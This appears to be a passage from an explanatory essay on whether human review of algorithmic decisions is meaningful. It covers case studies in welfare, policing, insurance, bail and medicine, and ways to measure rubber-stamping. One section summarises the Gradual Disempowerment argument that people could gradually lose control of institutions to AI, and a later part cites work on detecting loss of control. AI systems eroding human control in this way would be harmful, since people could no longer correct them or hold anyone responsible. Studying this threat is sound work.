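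An inspector could then test tracking directly. She might take 100 old files, change one fact in each so that the correct outcome reverses, and send them through the office's normal process, with both its software and its officers. If only 35 outcomes reverse, the process misses most of the changes that should matter. Someone still has to choose a pass mark, such as 80 or 95, but that is no vaguer than choosing a speed limit.

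This reply is persuasive for benefits offices and banks but much weaker for weapons, where states can keep their tests secret and few victims can bring a case. The December draft called for realistic simulations and for limits on area, duration and number of attacks. An outsider could in principle check all of these, but no international inspectorate exists to do so. Under the consensus rule, a state that dislikes a precise limit can also block it. The conditions can therefore be made exact, but the governments whose weapons they would restrict may not agree to do so.

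### When no single decision changes hands

Tracking and tracing apply to a particular system and the people around it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could lose control of its economy, culture and governments even if nobody hands over a decisive choice to AI.

The paper argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote, buy things and make laws, and partly because companies and governments need them to work, fight, pay taxes and come up with ideas. If AI does more of this work at lower cost, institutions need people less. A government that raises most of its revenue from AI companies, for instance, loses less if its citizens go on strike. Each organisation has a reason to adopt AI, because one that keeps slower and more expensive staff may lose to its rivals. These effects can also reinforce each other, as when companies that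 profit from AI lobby for rules that favour it. All of this could happen without any AI system seeking power, and the paper argues that people's loss of influence could become permanent.

Suppose careful officers decide each claim in every benefits office in a country. The ministry might still use AI to summarise public complaints, forecast spending and draft next year's eligibility rules, with an official approving each document. Each refusal could be traced to a person, but no one would be responsible for the overall direction of policy. Tracking would also be less reliable as a test of human control, because it takes human reasons as the standard. If officials form their view of what applicants need mainly from AI summaries, a system that follows those officials' reasons is partly following its own output.

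The evidence for this is mostly theoretical and historical. Kulveit and colleagues compare a possible future in which governments no longer need most people's labour with states that live on oil revenue. Those states depend less on taxpayers, which often makes them less responsive to their citizens. The comparison is useful but also suggests a limit to the argument, since Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them. Much depends on whether votes and courts would still restrain such governments, and no country has yet been in that position.

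The paper proposes measuring human influence over time. For benefits decisions, a ministry could track how often officers, courts and applicants succeed in changing an outcome that the software favours. A fall in that rate would be as ambiguous as a low override rate.

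## Do human reviewers change what the system recommends?

Researchers, auditors and journalists have studied real people in jobs similar to that of the imaginary officer with 200 proposed refusals on her screen. Their findings range from job-centre staff changing about one recommendation in 170 to judges rejecting more than half of the recommendations to keep someone in jail.

### Job centres in Poland

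In 2014 Polish job centres began using a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. About a third were placed in the third profile, lost access to most programmes and had no right of appeal. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the program took the answers to eight of its 24 questions, such as age and length of unemployment, from existing records. A counsellor asked the other 16, ticked the closest standard answers and received a profile, which she could change.

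Counsellors changed the profile in 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of them had done so at least once and therefore knew how. They could accept a profile without giving a reason, but to change it they had to type a justification that the ministry could check, and they saw a green warning that the system recorded every change. They were also short of time, since there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor in 2014. In 2015, 69% of interviews lasted at most four minutes, or 15 seconds per question.

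The figure of 0.58% covers only recorded changes, so it understates counsellors' influence. They could also affect the profile through the answers they ticked. The program offered 22 reasons why someone might struggle to take up work, but homelessness was not among them. One counsellor chose "too much competition" if she thought the only problem was the lack of an address. Another strategy was to make sure a homeless person was placed in the third profile, whatever the automatic score. The unemployed person could not see this use of discretion.

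Poland stopped using the tool in 2019, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person* (2020). Asking for reasons only from staff who disagree with a tool is still a concern, and a participant in the study of Avola, the tool for benefits caseworkers, also worried about it.

### Risk scores in Spain

When a woman in Spain reports abuse by a partner, police officers enter her answers to a series of questions into VioGén, a program that rates her risk of further violence from none to extreme. Her protection ranges from occasional discreet checks by officers at the lowest levels to an alarm button at the highest. Officers can raise the rating if they see a greater danger. Officials quoted in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprinted New York Times investigation, said police accept the rating about 95% of the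 time. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* gives the same figure from a 2014 study, so the officials' figure may date from then.

Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit, concluded that this amounts to leaving the decision to an algorithm. In a passage in the AI Incident Database, Eticas adds that officers raised the rating even less often when they felt overworked. The interior ministry, which had refused Eticas access to its data, told elDiario.es that the audit's 31 interviews were insignificant compared with more than five million assessments. That is a fair objection to the audit's findings from interviews, but it does not affect the 95% figure, which officials have given.

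The New York Times also found that in a judicial review of 98 killings, VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. Of all the women rated at negligible risk, 8% reported further harm, as did 14% of those rated at low risk. We can't tell from the killings alone whether officers should have overridden the ratings. We would need to know how many of the 55 files contained a warning that the questionnaire had missed. The government announced a major overhaul in January 2025, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), so the old acceptance rate may no longer hold.

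All of Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi, a system that estimates a prisoner's risk of reoffending and helps officials decide on parole (Planas Bou, *Catalunya usa un algoritmo para ayudar a decidir a qué presos concede*, 2021). An audit by the Spanish firm Dribia, based on data from 2015 to 2020, found no "serious discriminatory biases" by age, gender or nationality, Euronews (2024) reported. But staff often had no current assessment to follow or correct. Of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022, 5,785 had no valid assessment at the time, either because nobody had done one or because it had expired after six months, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had* (2025). The Catalan government planned to update the algorithm in 2025, but a better algorithm would not help when staff don't carry out the assessments.

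### 1.2 seconds per claim

Cigna, a large American health insurer, used software to flag claims that did not match its list of tests and the diagnoses that justified them, and the company's doctors signed the denials in batches. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal documents that the doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former colleague said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." One doctor alone denied 121,000 claims.

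ProPublica could not establish how many flagged claims Cigna's doctors approved, so the override rate is unknown. Better evidence is that the doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, too little time to read a medical file, and former employees said the doctors never saw one. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a claim for a $350 vitamin D test denied, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a denial.

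Cigna called ProPublica's description of the process "incorrect". It said the system speeds up payment for routine tests and that nobody goes without care, because the reviews take place after treatment. Hilton's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (2025) reports that Cigna also says the process is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". The list is simple, but that has no bearing on whether a doctor considered the claim.

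Patients sued, and at the end of March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed. Their health plan required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement because they controlled the software. The judge replied that this would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which conflicted with the plan's plain language. He was ruling on whether the patients had alleged enough, and has not found their account true. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) shows that the case was still open in August 2026, with two named plaintiffs. The documents predate California's SB 1120, which now reserves such decisions for licensed professionals.

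### Screeners who worked around a fault

Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that turns hundreds of data points about a family into a score from 1 to 20. If the tool scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

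A technical fault then fed wrong inputs into the model, including zeros in place of real figures, so some families got scores that were too low or too high. The county disclosed the fault, so De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, could recalculate the scores and compare them with what screeners had seen. Among calls that showed a score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. They also seem to have chosen well, since after investigating, social workers offered services to more than half of the underrated families, compared with 15% of the others.

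Screeners were worse at resisting false alarms. They investigated 66% of all calls with the "mandatory" label and 57% of those that had it only because of the fault. Some of these families may have needed a visit for reasons the model did not cover. Below the highest scores, there was no clear sign that screeners gave inflated scores less weight. The recalculated score is also only a prediction, and most of the errors were small.

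The screeners paid some attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of all calls both before and after it arrived, but among calls that should have had the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that screeners had heard the call and could look up the original records, where the family's history was still correct. The screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed. The data end in December 2017, and staff who have never worked without a score might not do as well.

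### Judges who disagreed and did worse

Bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city overrode their algorithm far more often than Spanish police or Polish counsellors did. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 18% of recommendations, including about 12% of those to release a defendant and over half of those to detain one.

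To find out whether these overrides helped, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss a court date or face a new arrest. If only 14 of the 80 lowest-scoring defendants would have done so, the judge chose worse than the algorithm. Fixing the number at 80 keeps a judge from looking worse merely for being lenient. Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done, but the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from similar defendants whom other judges had released.

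On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining tenth, who did better than the algorithm, overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so they probably made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after another defendant committed a serious violent offence while on release.

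These judges made their own decisions by almost any definition, which shows that a person can be fully in control and still make the outcome worse. It is less certain that this also holds for the benefits office. Bail judges in this city had one legal aim, and later events showed whether they had achieved it. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, whereas the Allegheny screeners had first-hand information from the caller. The city stopped using this version of the tool in early 2020, when the pandemic ended in-person interviews.

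### When the language model is wrong

Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan, from June to August 2025, of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) if they wished. One group received suggestions without errors, while the other received some with serious mistakes that the researchers had inserted. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted it, and those who got the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

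Although GPT-4o is now an old model, the researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the result depends on how doctors treat wrong advice rather than how often the model gives it. A bigger limitation is that every doctor in the trial had access to some AI advice. Good advice may have helped the first group and caused part of the gap, so we cannot tell from the trial whether wrong advice is worse than none.

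*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 study, compared doctors who had an AI assistant with doctors working alone. Doctors with the assistant gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 29 of 51 cases (57%). Doctors without it also gave that diagnosis in 19 of 47 (40%), and the difference was not statistically significant. Some doctors who appeared to defer to the AI would probably have made the same mistake without it, just as an officer who had only the old tax record might refuse the claim without a model's advice.

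Reviewers may also accept advice they do not much trust. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study of mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in correct ones but accepted half of the wrong ones. The same paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice of any kind. Specialists judging images from their own field may have more knowledge to base a decision on. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier research, also found experts less likely to follow incorrect advice.

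In the 2023 mammogram experiment, experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. *Augmentation or erosion*, which reviews the experiment, notes that the AI was simulated. The AI's first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A hospital would be unlikely to keep a product that failed so often, so these percentages are a poor guide to everyday practice.

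Some evidence from real clinics is reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors whose patients had used a chatbot before the consultation with notes by other doctors, and a classifier could barely tell the two sets apart. The doctors were evidently not copying the chatbot's text wholesale. But the trial did not plant errors, so we do not know whether the doctors would have caught any.

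### Advice that people resisted and still absorbed

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some decided alone, while others saw grades from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those who saw grades which AI they had.

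Participants largely resisted the advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI's advice. The researchers concluded that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a system's advice, rather than automation bias.

The advice still changed the results. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, although they knew which they were using. A regulator applying an involvement test would see that the professionals often disagreed with the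 system and would probably conclude that they had made the decisions. An influence test would be more likely to show that the system had changed who got the job.

The experiment ran in the summer of 2023. Its "jobs" involved adding up numbers, so real recruiters might behave differently. In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system. The centre's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends providing such guidance and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

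### Why reviewers go along

Much of the deference comes from a shortage of time, which employers often create. In early 2022, Cigna's dashboards allotted its doctors four minutes for a request for advance approval of treatment and two to five minutes for most drug requests, according to a ProPublica article republished by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group. Medical directors complained to a colleague that they could not do a good job in four minutes. These were individual reviews, separate from the batch denials, so even doctors who opened the file had a reason to choose the quickest answer they could defend.

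Fear of blame can have the same effect. The economist Alex Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protects a judge from blame if the defendant goes on to commit a crime. A benefits officer may reason the same way, since she is responsible for the mistake if she pays a claim against the model's advice and it turns out to be false.

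Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a contested election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, when public scrutiny was greater. After the election, they returned to their earlier behaviour. Rates of missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed, so the additional deference did little for public safety.

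Supervisors can also discourage officers from disagreeing with a system. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examines a tool that American immigration officers used when deciding whether to detain someone. In June 2017 the tool stopped recommending release. If officers had been assessing each person independently, their overrides should have risen sharply, because the tool now recommended detaining people it would previously have recommended releasing. Overrides rose only slightly, and supervisors became more likely to reverse officers' decisions to release someone. Officers may have taken the change as an instruction from above, which would mean they were obeying management more than trusting the tool.

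Requiring extra work from reviewers who disagree with the system influences them less than the Polish figures alone suggest. Allegheny's screeners needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory label, yet they declined to investigate a third of the calls that received one. They had independent information and enough time to use it, which the Polish counsellors mostly lacked. No study has varied time, information and paperwork separately in a real office, so it is hard to say which matters most.

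### Oversight as an excuse

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green, draws on earlier research and a survey of 41 such policies to argue that they have two flaws. First, people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require, because they struggle to tell good recommendations from bad ones. Second, the policies legitimise flawed tools. A government that might have rejected an unreliable model adopts it because an official will check the results. When the official fails to catch a mistake, the agency and the vendor can blame her.

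The second claim is more original, and it can hold even if reviewers catch some errors. Suppose the benefits office's model wrongly recommends refusing 50 people and officers catch 10 of them. If the office bought the model only because officers would review its output, the promise of review also helped cause the other 40 wrongful refusals. Evidence for this claim is harder to find than evidence of deference, because it requires knowing what an agency would have done without that promise. *El Estado algorítmico*, a Spanish legal study that discusses VioGén and RisCanvi, reaches a similar conclusion about the EU's AI Act. It describes the Act's oversight mandate as ineffective in practice and calls for a "reserve of humanity" in public decisions.

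Defenders of human review can argue that many of the failures come from bad design. Allegheny is their best example, because full automation would have let every faulty score through. Small changes can also help. In one experiment, participants classified images by their proportion of dark and light cells, and an AI gave wrong advice on one type of image. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of* reports that participants who were told the AI was wrong 20% of the time made errors on 13% of those images. The error rate was 20% among those told that it was right 80% of the time, which is the same information, and 29% among those told nothing.

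Another popular idea is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the recommendation, but the support for it is less consistent. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming in a face* found that accuracy fell steeply when an AI gave wrong advice on whether two photographs showed the same person, and cites early evidence that deciding first reduces the problem. But *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* found no significant difference in agreement with wrong advice between people who saw the advice from the start and those who saw it after a first decision, perhaps because there were few such cases. Reviewers also do not reliably improve with practice. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

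So the reply refutes the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but it doesn't answer much of Green's case. Allegheny's screeners did well with experience, access to the original records and the power to disagree. A law that only requires a human to review each case might guarantee the power to disagree, but not the other two. Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* also argues for testing oversight, on the grounds that it sometimes works and often fails.

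For the benefits office, this would mean testing the review on old files before using the model. If officers missed most of the outdated salaries even with more time and access to payslips, the office would have to fix the tax data or not use the model. It could no longer justify using the model on the grounds that an officer signs off.

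## How can a rubber stamp be told from justified agreement?

An office can't test its human review by override rates alone, because two officers can have the same override rate and opposite effects on applicants. Most of the figures from real offices are about overrides, which an office's software probably logs already.

In a hypothetical example, both officers receive the same 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and each changes 20. The careful officer corrects 18 errors and wrongly changes two correct recommendations. The random officer picks 20 files without reading any of them. Since one recommendation in 20 is wrong, he can expect to correct one error and wrongly change 19 correct recommendations.

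| | Careful officer | Random officer |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations changed | 20 | 20 |
| Errors corrected | 18 | 1 |
| Correct cases spoiled | 2 | 19 |
| Wrong decisions left | 34 | 68 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Error-catch rate | 36% | 2% |

Without review, the office would have made 50 wrong decisions. The careful officer removes about a third of them, while the random officer adds 18.

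A low override rate is just as hard to interpret. If the supplier improves the model until only five of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, an officer who makes no mistakes overrides 0.5%, slightly less than the counsellors in Poland's job centres did. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high rate doesn't prove quality either, and recommends also checking the reasons for rejections, the time reviewers spend and a selection of individual cases.

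An officer who rubber-stamps a recommendation would have confirmed it even if it had been wrong, while an officer who agrees for good reasons would not have. Both click "confirm" in ordinary files with correct recommendations, so an office needs other evidence to tell them apart.

### Too fast to have read the file

The easiest evidence to collect is the time between opening a file and confirming the recommendation. To set a minimum, the office could time experienced officers doing the quickest review that would still reveal a problem like the lost job. They would need to read the declared income, check the date of the tax record and look for a recent payslip. If the fastest of them takes 90 seconds, an officer who confirms a recommendation in 20 seconds has not reviewed the file. An office that allows only one minute per file fails this test regardless of what its logs show.

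The minimum review time depends on what the review is for. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, cites accounts of military officers who approved a targeting system's outputs in as little as twenty seconds. In these accounts, the officers mainly confirmed one demographic characteristic and did not examine how the system had classified the person. Twenty seconds may be enough to check that characteristic, but not to check whether the person is a legitimate target.

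A regulator applying an involvement test could use such a minimum time to show that there was no meaningful review, as with Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim, but a longer time would not show that the review was meaningful. The measured time must also include any time the reviewer spent on the application before the recommendation appeared.

A fall in the average review time is weaker evidence of rubber-stamping than a review time below the minimum needed to check a case. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. That can be sensible if confident predictions are usually right, since it leaves more time for doubtful cases.

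### Planting wrong recommendations

The error-catch rate is more informative, but an office can calculate it only if it knows which recommendations were wrong. One way to know is to plant the errors. For example, the office could take 40 closed files in which an appeal has established the right outcome, attach a wrong recommendation to each and mix them into the officers' normal queue. If officers correct 10 of them, the error-catch rate is 25%.

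With so few files, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 13% to 41%. If officers caught 41% of errors, they would correct ten or fewer out of 40 only about one time in 40, and if they caught 13%, they would correct ten or more about equally rarely. The office can therefore be fairly confident that its officers miss more than half of such errors, but it could not tell whether a training course had raised the catch rate from 25% to 35%. To measure the rate to within five percentage points, it would need about 290 planted errors.

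It also has to count the correct recommendations that officers change, because an officer who overrides everything would catch all 40 errors. In the opening example, the careful officer changes 36% of the wrong recommendations and 0.2% of the right ones, a difference of almost 36 points. The random officer changes 2% of each, so the difference is zero. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise defines effective oversight by whether it reduces harm, including the risks people introduce when they intervene.

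Auditors can test operating effectiveness directly by planting errors. An office could commit to catching at least 80% of wrongful refusals, and an auditor could check whether it does. The test can also identify reviewers who lack the power to correct mistakes, such as the assessors in Australia's aged care system, who would score zero however many mistakes they noticed. The error-catch rate is more relevant to the AI Act's requirement of effective oversight than to Article 22 of the GDPR. According to *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Article 22 concerns whether a person was present in the decision chain.

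A low rate doesn't prove that officers are rubber-stamping, because the design of the review may be at fault. To find out, the office could have a few officers repeat the test with more time and better records and see whether they catch far more.

The direction of the planted errors matters too. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The suggestion was too low for some teachers, who saw work that deserved an 8, and too high for others, who saw work that deserved a 2. A list marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so teachers could work out the right grade by counting. The researchers told half of the teachers that a colleague had suggested the grade, and the other half that an algorithm had.

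When the suggested grade was too low, teachers who thought it came from a colleague missed the right grade by 1.386 points on average. The researchers estimate that this error was 0.302 points (22%) larger when the suggestion was labelled as AI, though the raw averages differ by less, about 0.2 points (14%). When the suggested grade was too high, the label made no significant difference. A benefits office that tested its officers by planting only wrongful payments might therefore conclude that they are alert and miss that they let wrongful refusals through.

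The comparison with a human colleague separates deference to AI from deference to any suggestion. Even when the suggested grade came from a colleague, teachers' own grades were off by well over a point on a task that needed only counting. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology were least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. Megalokonomou says there that whether oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

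### A million fake weapons

For years, airport X-ray machines have sometimes added a fake gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and recorded whether the security officer noticed. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 of these tests on 728 officers at one European airport over four years. The fake items appeared in 2.9% of bags.

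Officers' scores on the fake images predicted how well they found real prohibited items. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to smuggle such items through the X-ray check, and the odds that an officer found the item rose by almost half for each standard deviation in the officer's score. But officers found real items less often than fake ones, so an officer who catches 90% of the fake items may catch fewer than 90% of the real ones.

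Judging an individual officer takes many tests. In periods when officers found fewer than 90% of the fake items, about 100 tests per person were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in officers' scores reflected real differences between them and the rest was chance. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if the results have consequences for the person, and reaching 0.8 took 214 tests on average over the whole study.

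A benefits office would struggle to reach those numbers. If ten officers share 1,000 files a month and the office plants errors at the airport's rate, each officer gets about three tests a month and needs almost three years to complete 100. The office would reach 100 tests in less than four months, so it could learn fairly soon how well its review works overall, but it would need much longer to learn which officers miss errors.

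### What the officer thought first

Without planted errors, an office can still learn something by recording an officer's view before she sees the recommendation. Psychologists call this arrangement a judge-advisor system: the judge gives an answer, receives advice and then gives a final answer. If the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice, one of the measures that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes:

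weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

An officer might read the application of the woman who lost her job and put the risk that the claim fails the rules at 20 out of 100. She then sees the model's score of 74 and revises her estimate to 47. The weight of advice is (47 − 20) / (74 − 20) = 0.5, so she moved halfway towards the model's score. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the score, and 1 would mean she adopted it. If her first estimate had also been 74, the formula would divide by zero, and nobody could tell whether she relied on the advice.

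The weight of advice could make an influence test more exact. For example, a law could apply when the weight is above 0.3, instead of whenever a score "materially influences" the outcome. But the measure does not show whether the person was right to give the advice that much weight. A weight of 0.5 was too high for a score based on an old salary, but it might have been too low for an accurate score.

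Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore propose two measures for yes-or-no decisions, both limited to cases where the person and the system at first disagree:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the system's answer, out of those where she was wrong and the system was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share in which she keeps her own answer, out of those where she was right and the system was wrong.

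An officer who always follows the AI's advice scores 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, while one who never changes her mind scores the reverse. Only an officer who can tell good advice from bad scores high on both.

Schemmer and colleagues tried this with 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that half of the AI's advice was wrong. When the AI gave no explanations, participants who disagreed with it switched to its answer in 29.6% of the cases where it was right (AI reliance) and kept their own in 71.9% of the cases where it was wrong (self-reliance). The researchers took the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. A simpler reading is that participants were stubborn, since they switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as to right advice, much as someone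 switching at random would.

When explanations highlighted the words behind the AI's answer, participants switched to 38.9% of its right answers and 30.6% of its wrong ones. This suggests some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the participants' final decisions were not significantly more accurate than their first answers.

A newer experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), found that explanations raised its overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the system presented its advice. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. An office that published only the overall figure could report progress even if its officers caught no more errors than before.

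### Too much trust, or trust in the wrong places

Officers can follow the system too often, or follow it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these two problems. It compares a real person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and accepts the AI's advice equally often, but always in the best cases to do so. Any gap between the two is "discrimination loss", which here means a failure to tell cases apart, not prejudice. "Reliance loss" is what the ideal decision-maker still loses by accepting advice too often or too seldom.

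A simplified version of the method can be applied to the two officers described at the start. If the files contain enough information to reveal all 50 errors, an officer who changes 20 recommendations can at best correct 20 errors and leave 30. So 30 of each officer's wrong decisions come from changing too few recommendations. Changing the wrong ones accounts for another four of the careful officer's wrong decisions and another 38 of the random officer's.

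Guo and colleagues applied their method to an earlier experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers had suspected that participants relied on the AI too much when it explained its answers. Participants did rely on it more than was ideal, but this hurt their performance only a little. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions. Telling such people to be more sceptical would not help much, because they would also reject more good advice.

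The same method gives qualified support to deciding before seeing the recommendation. In an experiment on predicting rearrests, people who first made their own prediction came closer to relying on the AI the ideal amount, but were slightly worse at choosing when to rely on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends an independent first judgement, written reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, and audits of a sample of agreements. Requiring reasons for both would at least remove the extra burden on officers who disagree.

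Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found three definitions of appropriate reliance. Ten studies consider only whether the person finally followed correct advice and rejected incorrect advice. By that measure, an officer who confirms all 1,000 recommendations without reading them relies appropriately in the 950 cases where the recommendation is correct. Another ten use the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two classify every combination of first answer, advice and final answer by whether the AI's influence was beneficial or detrimental.

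The approach of Schemmer and colleagues is best for exposing rubber stamps, because it leaves out files where the officer and the system agreed from the start. But a good officer rarely disagrees with a good system. If they differ on only 20 of 1,000 files, those 20 are all the evidence, which is another reason to plant errors. The published percentages are also a poor guide to how trained staff behave, since 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers.

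In one such study, *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026), 372 Danish primary care physicians made decisions about imaginary patients with suspected urinary tract infections before and after receiving a diagnostic signal. Some saw the signal as an AI prediction and others as an ordinary dipstick test of the same accuracy. But writing down a first answer takes time, and a hurried officer can type 50 for every applicant and then copy the score. A supervisor would easily notice this, because the officer's weight of advice would be exactly 1 in every file.

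### The same file with opposite recommendations

A flip test measures a recommendation's influence without asking officers for their own answer first. Ten officers might each decide the same 20 closed files. For each file, five officers see a recommendation to refuse and five see a recommendation to pay, which produces 100 decisions with each recommendation. If officers refuse 80% of the claims when the system recommends refusal and 30% when it recommends payment, the recommendation's influence is 50 percentage points.

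The result can differ sharply from the rate of agreement. If officers refused 80% of claims after a recommendation to refuse and 75% after a recommendation to pay, they would follow most recommendations to refuse, but the recommendation would raise the refusal rate by only five percentage points. Nearly all of their agreement would come from their own reading of the files. A perfect match between scores and refusals cannot provide this evidence of the recommendation's effect. The evidence would suit a law like Colorado's, under which the output must affect the outcome, though legislators would still have to choose how many points are enough.

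A careful officer may reasonably let an accurate system tip the balance in a close case, so influence is not always a sign of rubber-stamping. But when the file plainly shows that the applicant qualifies, the recommendation should make almost no difference. The office should therefore report the recommendation's influence separately for clear and close files. Fifty points of influence would be strong evidence of rubber-stamping in the clear files but might be justified reliance in the close ones.

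TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* describes a related experiment with 16 kinds of job and about a minute per résumé. Without AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the AI favoured one racial group, they chose that group up to 90% of the time, up to 40 percentage points more than without advice. The gap between results under opposite recommendations could be larger, so a regulator would have to specify which comparison it wants.

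With 100 decisions on each side, the margin of error on the 50 points is about 12 points either way, and somewhat more in practice because one officer's decisions tend to be alike. The design can also bias the result. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) shows that the way a study assigns cases to judges can make it underestimate the effect of a recommendation, since a judge's response to one case may depend on the others she has seen. For example, an officer who notices that half of the recommendations are absurd may stop following any of them.

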